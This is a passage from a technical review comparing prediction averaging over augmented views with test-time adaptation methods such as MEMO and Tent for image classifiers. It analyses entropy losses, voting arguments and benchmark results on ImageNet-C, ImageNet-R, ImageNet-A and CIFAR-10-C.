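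$$\text{risk of average} - \text{risk of original} = \frac{e_A - e}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

Harder views raise the risk through the first term, and disagreement lowers it through the second. Suppose the error rate is 30% on originals and 36% on views, and the answers differ on 14% of images. The average then has a risk of 29.5%, slightly below the original's 30%.

But a classifier has to choose a class. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, each tie counts as half an error, the second term disappears, and the error rate of the average is 33%, halfway between those of the two predictions. The apparent benefit of disagreement in this example comes from squared error, which penalises an undecided answer only lightly. With more than two predictions, averaging can reduce the error rate as well as squared error, depending on which answers the predictions share.

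Mattei and Garreau describe that dependence for large groups of independent predictions. As the group grows, its average approaches a limit. Once the group is large enough, each added member lowers the expected error on an image if the correct class scores highest in that limit, and raises it if a wrong class does. The theorem requires fairly strong technical conditions, but the same pattern appeared when they averaged many randomly thinned versions of one network that distinguished melanomas from benign growths in skin images. Log loss fell steadily as they added versions. Accuracy rose on the images where the limit was right, fell on those where it was wrong, and showed no clear trend overall.

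Averaging over views also corrects some predictions and makes others wrong, so its effect on accuracy depends on which happens more often. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found that averaging can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when it raises accuracy overall.

### The voting argument

Farina and colleagues also argue for averaging in terms of error rates, by treating the views as voters. Suppose that there are two classes and $N$ independent votes, each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The majority is wrong with probability

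$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{k=\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\varepsilon^k (1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$$

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if votes are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority errs less often as the odd number of voters grows. With five votes and an error of 0.30 per vote, the majority errs with probability 0.163. If each vote is more likely wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority err more often. With an error of 0.60 per vote, the majority of five errs with probability 0.683.

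Farina and colleagues extend the argument from votes to averaged probabilities by assuming that the network is calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. The average probability of a class should then be close to its share of the votes. They conclude that the error of the averaged prediction is a realistic lower bound on the error of a single prediction. The argument requires independence, better-than-chance accuracy and calibration, each of which is doubtful for views of a corrupted image.

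Independence fails because views of one image share its content and corruption, so some images are hard in nearly every view and others are easy. The table compares two invented test sets, each with an overall single-view error of 0.30. In the uniform set, every image has a view error of 0.30. In the mixed set, 60% of images have a view error of 0.10 and 40% have one of 0.60. In both sets, the votes are independent once the image is fixed.

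| Number of votes | Majority error, uniform set | Majority error, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.278 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.338 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.400 |

On the mixed set, voting lowers the error slightly with a few votes but raises it with many. With enough votes, the majority is wrong on every image in the harder 40%. An overall error below one half therefore does not ensure that voting helps, because the error has to be below one half on each image. Farina and colleagues list the shared source image among the limitations of their argument.

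With two classes, beating chance means being right more than half the time, which is enough for a majority vote to help. With 1,000 classes, it only means being right more than 0.1% of the time, which is far too low to ensure that voting helps. If 30% of an image's views give the correct class and 40% give one particular wrong class, the wrong class wins. But 30% can be enough for the correct class to win if the wrong votes are scattered over many classes. A standard ResNet-50 is wrong on about 61% of ImageNet-C images. Whether voting helps there depends on how concentrated the wrong votes are, although the two-class formula would predict that it makes matters worse.

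Calibration describes many predictions on average and need not hold for the views of one image. Suppose two views give a cat a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05. The cat wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is 0.38 and it loses under averaging because the third view is much more confident than the other two. Farina and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated on original images but markedly overconfident on augmented ones. Their method, ZERO, therefore ignores the selected views' confidence values and counts only their votes.

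Farina and colleagues tested the claim that averaging lowers the error, using different images of the same class instead of views of one image. For each class in ImageNet and four related datasets, they averaged CLIP's predictions over all the images with that label. On every dataset, the error of this average was lower than CLIP's mean error on the separate images. The 50 photographs of each class in the ImageNet validation set show different animals, backgrounds and lighting, so CLIP's errors on them are much closer to independent than its errors on 50 crops of one photograph. The test therefore shows that pooling different pictures of a class helps, but not how much is gained by pooling altered copies of a single picture.

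### The two parts of marginal entropy

MEMO's loss, marginal entropy, divides exactly into two parts. Write $p_i$ for the network's prediction on view $i$ and $\bar{p}$ for the average over $B$ views. Since $\bar{p}_c$ is the mean of the $p_{ic}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_c p_{ic}\log \bar{p}_c$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p_{ic}$ inside the sum gives

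$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)}_{\text{mean entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_c p_{ic}\log\frac{p_{ic}}{\bar{p}_c}}_{\text{Jensen–Shannon divergence}}$$

The mean entropy measures the average uncertainty of the network's predictions on individual views. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far those predictions lie from their average. It is never negative, and it is zero when all views get the same prediction.

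In the example, the three views have entropies of 0.856, 0.898 and 0.943, with a mean of 0.899. Their divergences from the average prediction are 0.009, 0.029 and 0.020, with a mean of 0.019. The marginal entropy is the sum of these two means, 0.918, so only about 2% of it comes from disagreement between views.

Marginal entropy is the sum of the views' mean entropy and their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues chose it because lowering each view's entropy reduces only the first part. But the loss depends on the views only through their average prediction, so it can be the same whichever part the entropy comes from. Marginal entropy is 0.69 both when two views each get an even split between cat and dog, which is all indecision, and when one is classified with certainty as a cat and the other as a dog, which is all disagreement. A gradient step can therefore lower marginal entropy by making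 each prediction more confident, without improving agreement.

### Which views drive the gradient

The gradient shows which of these changes a step will aim for. It is simplest to calculate it for the class scores, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. For a single prediction $p$ with scores $z$, *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* derives the gradient of its entropy. The 2026 paper obtains, with the sign reversed to show the direction of descent,

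$$-\frac{\partial H(p)}{\partial z_c} = p_c\,\big(\log p_c + H(p)\big)$$

An entropy minimisation step raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H(p)}$ and lowers the others. For the original image in the example, this threshold is 0.389, so the scores of classes 1 and 2, which have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, both rise. The leading class's score always rises the most, so lowering the entropy of a single prediction on its own doesn't change its answer.

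Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, derive the corresponding formula for marginal entropy. For view $j$ and class $c$,

$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar{p})}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\,\log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{\bar{p}_{c'}}$$

Each term compares two classes. The logarithm sets the direction, towards whichever class has the higher average probability. The product $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ weights view $j$'s contribution and is large only if the network gives both classes substantial probability on that view.

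The table applies both formulas to the example. It shows how a step would change each view's scores for classes 1, 2 and 3, per unit of learning rate, with the common factor of 1/3 left out.

| View | Leading class | Lowering the view's own entropy | Lowering marginal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.026, +0.081, −0.107 | −0.005, +0.086, −0.081 |
| B | 2 | −0.092, +0.232, −0.140 | +0.015, +0.140, −0.156 |
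| C | 1 | +0.125, +0.011, −0.136 | +0.044, +0.108, −0.152 |

View C gets the same prediction as the original image, and the two losses favour different classes there, as Tent's and MEMO's did above. But if the network can change only three numbers shared by all the views, the two losses lead to nearly the same step. Averaged over the views, the changes are (+0.020, +0.108, −0.128) for separate entropies and (+0.018, +0.111, −0.130) for marginal entropy. Disagreement between the views makes up only a small part of the marginal entropy here, so including it changes the step little.

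If the network gives one class all the probability on view $j$, that view contributes nothing to the gradient, because $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ is zero for every pair of different classes. For example, if the network is certain of a cat on two views and certain of a dog on a third, the marginal entropy is 0.64 and all of it comes from disagreement between the views, yet the gradient is exactly zero. Sukumar and Thayasiyam extend this result to any choice of adjustable parameters, using the chain rule to get the gradient for the parameters from the gradient for the scores. Real softmax outputs never give one class all the probability, so in practice the contribution is very small instead of zero.

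Confident views still count in the average, so they influence which way the predictions for uncertain views move. A few confidently wrong views can direct the step even though their own predictions hardly change. Some methods, including ZERO and several related ones for CLIP, first discard all but the most confident views. The views they keep are those that contribute least to any later gradient step.

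Sukumar and Thayasiyam also construct a step that lowers the loss while the views move further apart. With three views, four classes and a step size of 0.05, the parts change as follows:

| Quantity | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal entropy | 1.0714 | 1.0699 |
| Mean entropy of the views | 0.7004 | 0.6985 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.3709 | 0.3714 |

The average entropy of the views' predictions falls by more than their divergence rises, so the marginal entropy falls. The changes are tiny, and one constructed case does not show how often this happens with real images, but it disproves the common claim that minimising marginal entropy necessarily makes the views agree.

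These formulas give the direction in which the loss would move the scores if each score could change freely. In a real network the scores share parameters, so changing the scores for one view also changes them for the others. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured this effect in CLIP during test-time prompt tuning, which applies marginal entropy minimisation to the vectors that represent the words of the class descriptions. The scores moved in the direction given by the gradient in 61.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The percentage may be different for MEMO on a ResNet, because MEMO adjusts the whole image network.

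### When the average keeps its answer

If the step favours the class that already leads the average, the average should rarely change its answer. Farina and colleagues state this as their Proposition 2.1. Let $\hat{c}$ be the leading class of the averaged prediction before the update, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which the update lowers the probability of $\hat{c}$ on view $i$. If the update fully minimises the marginal entropy, and if

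$$\bar{p}_\theta(\hat{c} \mid x) > \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\delta_i$$

then $\hat{c}$ still leads the average afterwards.

The right side of the condition is the total drop in the average probability of $\hat{c}$, so the condition means that this probability is still above zero after the update. When entropy is fully minimised, it is zero and only one class has any probability, so that class must be $\hat{c}$.

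The inequality is very weak because softmax gives every class a positive probability, so any ordinary update satisfies it. The proof depends on the assumption of zero entropy, which one gradient step does not come close to meeting. In the example, a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers marginal entropy only from 0.918 to 0.888. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition covers only full minimisation, and they support the broader claim by counting.

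They ran test-time prompt tuning on CLIP and found that the update left the leading class of the average unchanged for 95.73% of images on ImageNet, 95.55% on ImageNet-A, 96.78% on ImageNet-R, 94.86% on ImageNet-V2 (a newer set of test photographs) and 91.23% on ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings). The claim is therefore a good approximation for this model and this kind of tuning. The leading class still changed for between 3% and 9% of images, which is enough to affect a comparison between methods that differ by a few percentage points. None of the five sets contains artificially corrupted photographs, and prompt tuning leaves the image network unchanged, whereas MEMO adjusts all of it.

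Farina and colleagues combine the proposition with the voting argument. If averaged predictions are more accurate than single predictions, and the update doesn't change the class that the average predicts, then the unchanged network's averaged prediction is at least as accurate as the adapted network's prediction on the original image. The gradient step would then be unnecessary. For corrupted images and AugMix views, the least certain assumption is that the average is more accurate than the prediction on the original image, for the same reasons that the voting argument is uncertain.

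The proposition does not limit how the update changes the prediction on the original image. MEMO's loss includes only the views, but the update also changes the original's scores because they depend on the same parameters. In the example, the step increases class 2's lead in the average from 0.083 to 0.126. It also shrinks class 1's lead on the original image, and a large enough learning rate switches that answer to class 2, while the average's answer never changes. Entropy minimisation could therefore raise or lower MEMO's accuracy substantially without changing the average's answer.

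### What the mathematics cannot settle

The switch to class 2 in the example is a mistake, but it would be a correction if class 2 were the correct label, even though every probability, entropy and gradient would be the same. Any proof that a method improves accuracy therefore needs a further assumption about how often the network's predictions on views favour the true class.

Final entropy can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an online method based on entropy minimisation, five times on ImageNet-C images with zoom blur at severity 5, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. All five runs ended with entropy between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. DeYO carries its changes from image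 to image, so small differences between runs can grow. MEMO resets after every image, so its results should vary less between runs.

For a given network and type of corruption, plain averaging improves accuracy if and only if the average is right more often than the original prediction on the images where the two differ. MEMO improves accuracy if and only if its update corrects more predictions on the original images than it makes wrong. Checking either condition requires labelled test images.

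## Direct comparisons on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

The benchmarks supply those labels, and Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MEMO, used them to compare it with plain averaging and single-image batch-norm re-estimation on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They also ran batch-norm re-estimation on 256 images and Tent on 64. These results are several years old but still relevant, because few later papers compare averaging and adaptation directly.

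### The networks and the results

The main comparison covers four networks. Three are ResNet-50s, one standard and two trained for robustness. Of those two, one was trained on images altered by AugMix and by DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through image-to-image networks. The other was trained with MoEx and CutMix, which mix the features or patches of different training images. The fourth network is RVT*-small, a small vision transformer, which is a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It contains some batch-normalisation layers, so all the methods apply to it.

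Averaging and MEMO used the same AugMix recipe, with 64 views per image. For the transformer, Zhang and colleagues retuned MEMO on the four reserved corruptions and chose AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The figures below are mCE for ImageNet-C and percentage error rates for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so lower is better.

| Test set | Network | Unadapted | Plain averaging | Batch-norm, 1 image | MEMO | Batch-norm, 256 images | Online Tent |
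|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| | DeepAugment+AugMix | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 43.5 |
| | MoEx+CutMix | 74.8 | 75.7 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 54.0 |
| | RVT*-small | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 46.8 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 57.7 |
| | DeepAugment+AugMix | 53.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
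| | MoEx+CutMix | 64.5 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 58.7 |
| | RVT*-small | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| | DeepAugment+AugMix | 96.1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| | MoEx+CutMix | 91.9 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| | RVT*-small | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 | 78.3 | 82.1 |

No method is best on all three test sets. Averaging hurts on ImageNet-C, helps on ImageNet-R and is often best on ImageNet-A. The batch methods, by contrast, are strongest on ImageNet-C and mostly harmful on ImageNet-A. MEMO improves on the unadapted network in all twelve rows, and Zhang and colleagues regard this consistency as its main advantage.

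### ImageNet-C: averaging hurts and batches help

Averaging raised the mCE of every network by 0.9 to 3.6 points. For ResNet-50, the increase was 1.2 points, which corresponds to just under one percentage point of error. MEMO lowered mCE by 6.8 points for ResNet-50, or roughly five percentage points of error, and by 3.8 to 8.8 points for the other networks.

These results fit the theoretical warning that averaging improves accuracy only if combining the views helps more than the extra distortion hurts. The network trained with AugMix lost 1.6 points from averaging, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50, which had never seen AugMix images. Training on such images was evidently not enough to make averaging helpful, although the AugMix-trained network also had more correct answers to lose.

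The three ResNet-50s improved much more when adapted on batches. Re-estimating the statistics from 256 images lowered the standard network's mCE by 15.1 points, and online Tent lowered it by 22.3. Both methods benefit because all images in a batch share the same corruption, and online Tent also retains what it learns from batch to batch across all 50,000 images.

Episodic Tent resets after every batch of 64, which separates these two advantages. Its mCE on the standard ResNet-50 was 64.7, so carrying the changes forward accounts for 10.3 points of online Tent's 22.3-point improvement. Episodic Tent still beat MEMO on all three ResNet-50s, so for these networks, 64 different pictures with the same corruption were more useful than 64 altered copies of one picture. But it did worse than re-estimating the statistics on 256 images without a gradient step. The two methods use different batch sizes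 and mixtures of statistics, so this does not show that Tent's entropy step is harmful.

The order changes on RVT*-small, where MEMO reached an mCE of 40.6, ahead of re-estimation on 256 images at 44.3 and online Tent at 46.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the batch methods may be sensitive to the architecture. They tried other optimisers and settings for Tent on this network, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent generally worked better, and letting Tent tune all parameters lowered its mCE only to 44.7. Poor tuning of Tent is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Results from one transformer cannot show whether this order holds for transformers in general.

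### ImageNet-R: both approaches help

On renditions, averaging lowered the error of all four networks by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. MEMO lowered it more, by 4.0 to 8.5 points. Averaging probably lowers error on renditions, after raising it on corrupted images, because a drawing or a plush toy is unusual but undamaged. AugMix removes some detail from the image but does not add to existing noise or blur.

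Using a batch helps less on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C, probably because the shift in ImageNet-R is less uniform than a corruption. For the standard ResNet-50, re-estimating the normalization statistics from 256 images instead of one lowered the error on ImageNet-R by a further 1.4 percentage points. On ImageNet-C, the same change lowered mCE by 9.8 points, which is about 7.5 percentage points of error.

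MEMO, using a single image, was competitive with the batch methods and beat re-estimation on 256 images for three of the four networks. Online Tent beat MEMO by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the ResNet-50s but was 6.9 points worse on the transformer. Tent's lead on this test set came from carrying its changes forward from batch to batch. When Tent was reset after each batch, its errors on the three ResNet-50s rose to 61.0%, 50.1% and 63.9%, all worse than MEMO's.

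The original results table misstates MEMO's improvement for the MoEx+CutMix network on ImageNet-R. It lists 3.3 points, but the error fell from 64.5% to 59.4%, a drop of 5.1 points. MEMO's lead over averaging is 3.3 points, which may explain the mistake. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) later reran MEMO on the same three ResNet-50s with 16 views per image. The MoEx+CutMix network's accuracy rose from 35.52% to 40.65%, which confirms the larger improvement. All three ImageNet-R results were within 0.1 points of the originals, so MEMO's gains on renditions are reproducible and do not need 64 views.

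The benefit of averaging depends on the choice of views. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that combining predictions over zoomed-in views raised accuracy on ImageNet-A but lowered it on ImageNet-R. Zooming in can remove a distracting background from a photograph, whereas zooming out was more useful for abstract pictures such as sketches and other renditions. The finding that averaging helps on ImageNet-R therefore applies to AugMix views, not to every kind of augmentation.

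### ImageNet-A: averaging often wins

ImageNet-A is the only one of the three sets on which averaging regularly beat MEMO, with lower error on the standard ResNet-50, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and the transformer. The standard ResNet-50's result means little because the test set consists of pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong. The transformer's result is more informative. Averaging lowered its error from 73.9% to 68.9%, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8%.

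Zhang and colleagues added two larger networks for this test set, both ResNeXt-101s, which have 101 layers and are wider than ResNet-50. One was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was pretrained on billions of Instagram images.

| Network | Unadapted | Plain averaging | Batch-norm, 1 image | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 90.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 43.2 |

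Averaging beat MEMO by 1.1 points on the network trained only on ImageNet, but MEMO beat averaging by 5.9 on the pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may combine well with large-scale pretraining. This is plausible because a stronger network classifies more of the augmented views correctly, so the entropy step moves it in a better direction. But the supporting evidence comes from one network, and averaging did slightly better on the transformer, which was also far more accurate than ResNet-50 on this set.

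These photographs share no common distortion for the batch methods to correct. Re-estimating the stored statistics on 256 images made three of the four networks in the main comparison worse, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and online Tent made the transformer worse by 8.2 points. Replacing half of the stored statistics with values from a batch of these photographs probably only adds sampling noise.

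Views avoid this problem because they concern only the picture at hand. They may also help by changing the framing, which has little to do with recognising unusual objects. *ImageNet-Hard* found a strong centre bias in ImageNet-A by cropping and enlarging each picture around nine positions. A picture counted as solved at a position if any enlargement there gave the right answer, and the share of pictures solved was about 25 percentage points higher at the centre than at the worst position. Zooming in on the centre brought ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, to 24.69% accuracy, compared with 11.21% for the best ResNet-50 with ordinary MEMO. The networks differ, so this is not a direct comparison of zooming and MEMO, but it shows how much framing can matter on this set.

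### The missing control

MEMO outperforms averaging on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that adaptation plays a crucial role. Their conclusion is fair if adaptation includes changing the normalisation statistics. The result is weaker evidence that the entropy minimisation step helps, because MEMO also re-estimates the batch-norm statistics and changes how the final prediction is read out.

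Re-estimation, the gradient step and the readout are separate choices, which together give eight possible methods. The ResNet-50 results cover four of them:

| Batch-norm re-estimation | Gradient step | Readout | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (error, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Original image | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| No | No | Average over views | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| Yes | No | Original image | 71.4 | 61.1 |
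| Yes | No | Average over views | Not reported | Not reported |
| No | Yes | Original image | Not reported | Not reported |
| No | Yes | Average over views | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yes | Yes | Original image | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Average over views | Not reported | Not reported |

Re-estimation alone (third row) lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 5.3 points, compared with 6.8 for MEMO. The corresponding reductions were 2.3 and 3.8 points for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 3.8 and 5.7 points for MoEx+CutMix. For these three networks, one forward pass without augmented views or gradients gave most of MEMO's improvement on ImageNet-C. For the transformer, re-estimation gave only 1.4 of MEMO's 8.8 points.

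The entropy step accounts for more of the gain on ImageNet-R. Re-estimation alone gave 2.8 of the 5.1 points for ResNet-50, half the gain for the DeepAugment+AugMix network, and smaller shares for the other two. Re-estimation alone came within 0.2 points of averaging on all three ResNet-50s, with a small fraction of the computation.

The most useful missing result is the fourth row, averaging with re-estimated statistics. It would take about as much compute as ordinary averaging and would give the baseline the same statistical correction as MEMO. If the separate effects of averaging and re-estimation add up, the result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C would be roughly 76.7 + 1.2 − 5.3 = 72.6.

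| Network | ImageNet-C: estimated averaging with batch-norm | ImageNet-C: MEMO | ImageNet-R: estimated averaging with batch-norm | ImageNet-R: MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | 52.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| MoEx+CutMix | 71.9 | 69.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| RVT*-small | 51.6 | 40.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

On these estimates, MEMO would keep a lead of about three mCE points on ImageNet-C for the ResNet-50s and a large lead for the transformer. On ImageNet-R, its lead over averaging would disappear for two of the four networks. The estimates come from arithmetic rather than measurement, and the true values could be higher or lower. If averaging and re-estimation correct the same images, their joint effect will be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect could also be larger than the sum, because re-estimation might correct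 for distortion that the augmented views introduce. Medeiros, for example, concludes that a mismatch in batch-norm statistics made the losses from averaging worse on small medical images.

Two results from the same paper avoid the difficulty because neither averaging nor MEMO re-estimates batch-norm statistics. One is the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-A, where MEMO's 5.9-point lead must come from the gradient step, the readout or both. The other is CIFAR-10-C, where the network has no batch-norm layers and MEMO's average error was only 0.3 points below averaging's. Because these margins differ so much, we can't assume that the gradient step accounts for a fixed share of MEMO's lead elsewhere.

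Re-estimation can also put MEMO at a disadvantage. On ImageNet-A, re-estimation alone raised the transformer's error by 0.5 points, and MEMO's error was 0.9 points higher than averaging's. That gap might have been smaller if MEMO had not used re-estimation.

Uneven tuning is a smaller source of unfairness. Zhang and colleagues tuned MEMO's settings but did not search for the best views for averaging or try giving the original image more weight. Gentler views might have reduced the damage from averaging on ImageNet-C. Their experiments therefore compare MEMO only with averaging over AugMix views and do not settle whether averaging can work at all.

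### How much the missing error bars matter

The paper gives no error bars for any of these results. Random choices during a run and the limited number of test images both make them uncertain.

The first is probably small for methods that reset after each image, because the random draws for different images are independent and largely cancel over thousands of them. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give some indication of the scale in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*. They ran twelve adaptation methods three times each on ImageNet-R with ViT-B/32, and no standard deviation exceeded 0.16 percentage points, but they did not test MEMO or averaging.

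The second can be estimated. Let $n$ be the number of pictures and $d$ the share on which exactly one of two methods is right. When the difference in error is small, its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The paper does not report $d$, but 15% is a reasonable value for illustration. With ImageNet-R's 30,000 images, that gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. MEMO's smallest lead over averaging there is 1.8 points, about eight standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. ImageNet-C has more images, so its standard error would be even smaller for the same $d$.

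ImageNet-A has only 7,500 pictures, so the standard error doubles to 0.45 points. Averaging leads by 0.9 points on the transformer, or two standard errors, and MEMO leads by 0.5 points on MoEx+CutMix, or about one. Neither lead is strong evidence that the methods differ. The results suggest that both methods help on ImageNet-A and perform similarly on most networks, but that MEMO is clearly better on the Instagram-pretrained network, where it leads by about thirteen standard errors.

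### Later results with other classifiers

The closest later match is *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced EATA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain and redundant pictures. Its experiments include averaging, MEMO, re-estimation and Tent on a ResNet-50, for ImageNet-C at severity 5. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the error rates are:

| Method | Error at severity 5 (%) |
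|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0 |
| Plain averaging | 82.3 |
| MEMO | 76.1 |
| Batch-norm re-estimation, 256 images | 66.5 |
| Online Tent | 57.4 |
| EATA | 52.2 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the original comparison, although averaging now has little effect on the error. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the paper probably reuses Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-R errors for averaging, re-estimation, MEMO and Tent, which are identical to the published ones. The ImageNet-C figures for averaging and MEMO may also be reused, since Zhang and colleagues released their full results as data files.

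A 2024 successor, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, reports somewhat different figures for MEMO and uses a ResNet-50 with a different starting error on ImageNet-R. It also adds a larger vision transformer, ViT-Base. Its main comparisons omit averaging, but it does compare MEMO with Tent. The table shows the paper's accuracies converted to error rates.

| Test set | Network | Unadapted | Batch-norm re-estimation | MEMO | Online Tent |
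|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 76.9 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ViT-Base | 60.2 | – | 54.4 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet-R | ViT-Base | 47.5 | – | 42.5 | 45.8 |

The ResNet-50 rows repeat the earlier pattern. On ImageNet-R, MEMO again beat Tent on a transformer, by 3.3 points. But on ImageNet-C, Tent beat MEMO by 8.3 points on ViT-Base, whereas MEMO had beaten Tent on RVT*-small. So MEMO does not beat batch methods on corrupted images for every transformer. ViT-Base uses layer normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each input, so Tent's gain on this network came from tuning scales and shifts, not from re-estimating batch statistics.

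The same experiments also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, MEMO raised it from 12.6% to 19.5% for ResNet-50 and from 7.5% to 35.6% for ViT-Base. On ImageNet-R, MEMO raised it from 5.0% to 32.1% for ViT-Base, although accuracy improved by five points. This is expected, because MEMO's loss rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Tent's calibration error for ViT-Base was 8.8% on ImageNet-C and 7.4% on ImageNet-R. MEMO's higher calibration error is a drawback for anyone who uses the probabilities as well as the answer, for instance to decide when to ask a person.

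Some MEMO results in newer papers match those in other papers so closely that they seem to be reused, so they should not count as separate replications. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports average accuracies of 23.9%, 31.2% and 39.1% for MEMO on three classifiers. Its figures for the first classifier are within 0.1 points of the 2022 EATA results on every corruption. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also reports an average of 39.1% for MEMO, and its figures are within 0.2 points of the *Adapt in the Wild* figures for the third classifier on every corruption.

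Most current work compares adaptation methods only with one another. *SPeaR* (2026) tests two versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-C. Its baselines are Tent, EATA and other methods that learn from a stream of images, and they don't include averaging or MEMO. The main ResNet-50 comparison on ImageNet-C in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out both. Its method, OriTTA, averaged 49.6% accuracy when images arrived one at a time in random order, and Tent averaged 24.1%.

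OriTTA uses a batch size of one, but unlike MEMO it carries its changes forward and stores earlier pictures, so by the end of the stream it has learned from thousands of examples of the same corruption. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure what a method could achieve if it had to treat every picture as the first. Results with a batch size of one can also vary more between runs. In the same test, three other recent online methods had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, far larger than those Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet-R with batches of 64.

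Liu and colleagues come closest to a new test of averaging, because their method, TACT, uses augmented views without a gradient step. TACT finds the directions in which the network's internal features vary most between views of a picture, treats them as irrelevant to the class, and removes them from the features before predicting. On ImageNet-R, this raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 41.8% to 43.6%, compared with 42.1% for Tent and 48.8% for SHOT, an adaptation method. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for every method using labelled test data, so all these results are somewhat inflated. They could also have calculated an averaged prediction from the features TACT computes for each view, with almost no extra computation, but they did not include one in the comparison.

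Recent experiments therefore neither confirm nor overturn the original pattern for averaging on classifiers of this kind. The evidence that averaging hurts on ImageNet-C and helps on ImageNet-R still comes mainly from three ResNet-50s and one small transformer, all tested with AugMix views. Adaptation methods have improved much since then, particularly on streams of corrupted images, but their reported gains are over unadapted networks and other adaptation methods. It is unknown how much of that progress would remain in a comparison with averaging that uses re-estimated statistics.

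## Results by corruption type and severity

A method's average error over many corruptions can hide the ones on which it increases error. CIFAR-10-C has 75 conditions, one for each corruption at each severity. Zhang and colleagues published the errors of plain averaging and MEMO for all 75, and Guha Majumdar and Saha later compared batch-norm re-estimation and Tent condition by condition. Plain averaging fails on some strong corruptions, and batch-norm re-estimation and Tent fail on some mild ones.

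### Averaging and MEMO on a network without batch normalisation

Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-26 trained with ordinary crops and mirror images. At test time, averaging and MEMO both used the same kind of AugMix views. Over the 75 conditions, the unadapted network's mean error was 22.5%. Averaging lowered it to 19.9% and MEMO to 19.6%.

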